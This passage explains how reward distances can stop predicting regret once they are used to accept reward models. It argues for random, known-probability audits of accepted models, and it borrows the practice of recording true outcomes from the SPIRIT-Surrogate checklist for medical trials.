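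A reward distance can also stop predicting regret once it is used to decide which reward models to accept. Developers who know that a low distance gets a reward model accepted may tune their models to lower it, for instance by collecting preference data only in the regions that the coverage distribution covers. The distance would then fall, but regret might not.

A less visible problem is that the team gets no new data on the reward models it accepts if it trains only on those in the uncertain middle. Schultzberg proves that no test on the remaining data can then reveal the failure rate among accepted changes, even if it has risen to 100%. He proposes testing a random share of them anyway. For a team that accepts 50 reward models a year and audits a tenth of them, five audits have a 67% chance of finding at least one failure if a fifth of the accepted models are bad, but only a 23% chance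 if one in twenty is.

The reward models to audit have to be chosen at random, with known probabilities. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that such an audit gives valid estimates even when the model of the judge's errors is wrong, as long as the human labels are right. The probabilities can be unequal. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) shows how to allocate a fixed budget of true-outcome measurements, measuring most often where the result could change a decision and where the surrogate leaves the most doubt. A reward model just under the threshold, from a family with widely scattered results, would then be more likely to get a full training run than one far below the threshold.

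SPIRIT-Surrogate, a checklist for planning medical trials that rely on a surrogate, advises researchers to consider recording the true outcome even when the trial is too small to draw conclusions from it. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, explain that such data are vital for validating surrogates and detecting harm. An AI developer can follow this advice with little extra work. Every reward model that goes into production has a policy trained on it, so the team only has to record the reward distance before training and the result afterwards.
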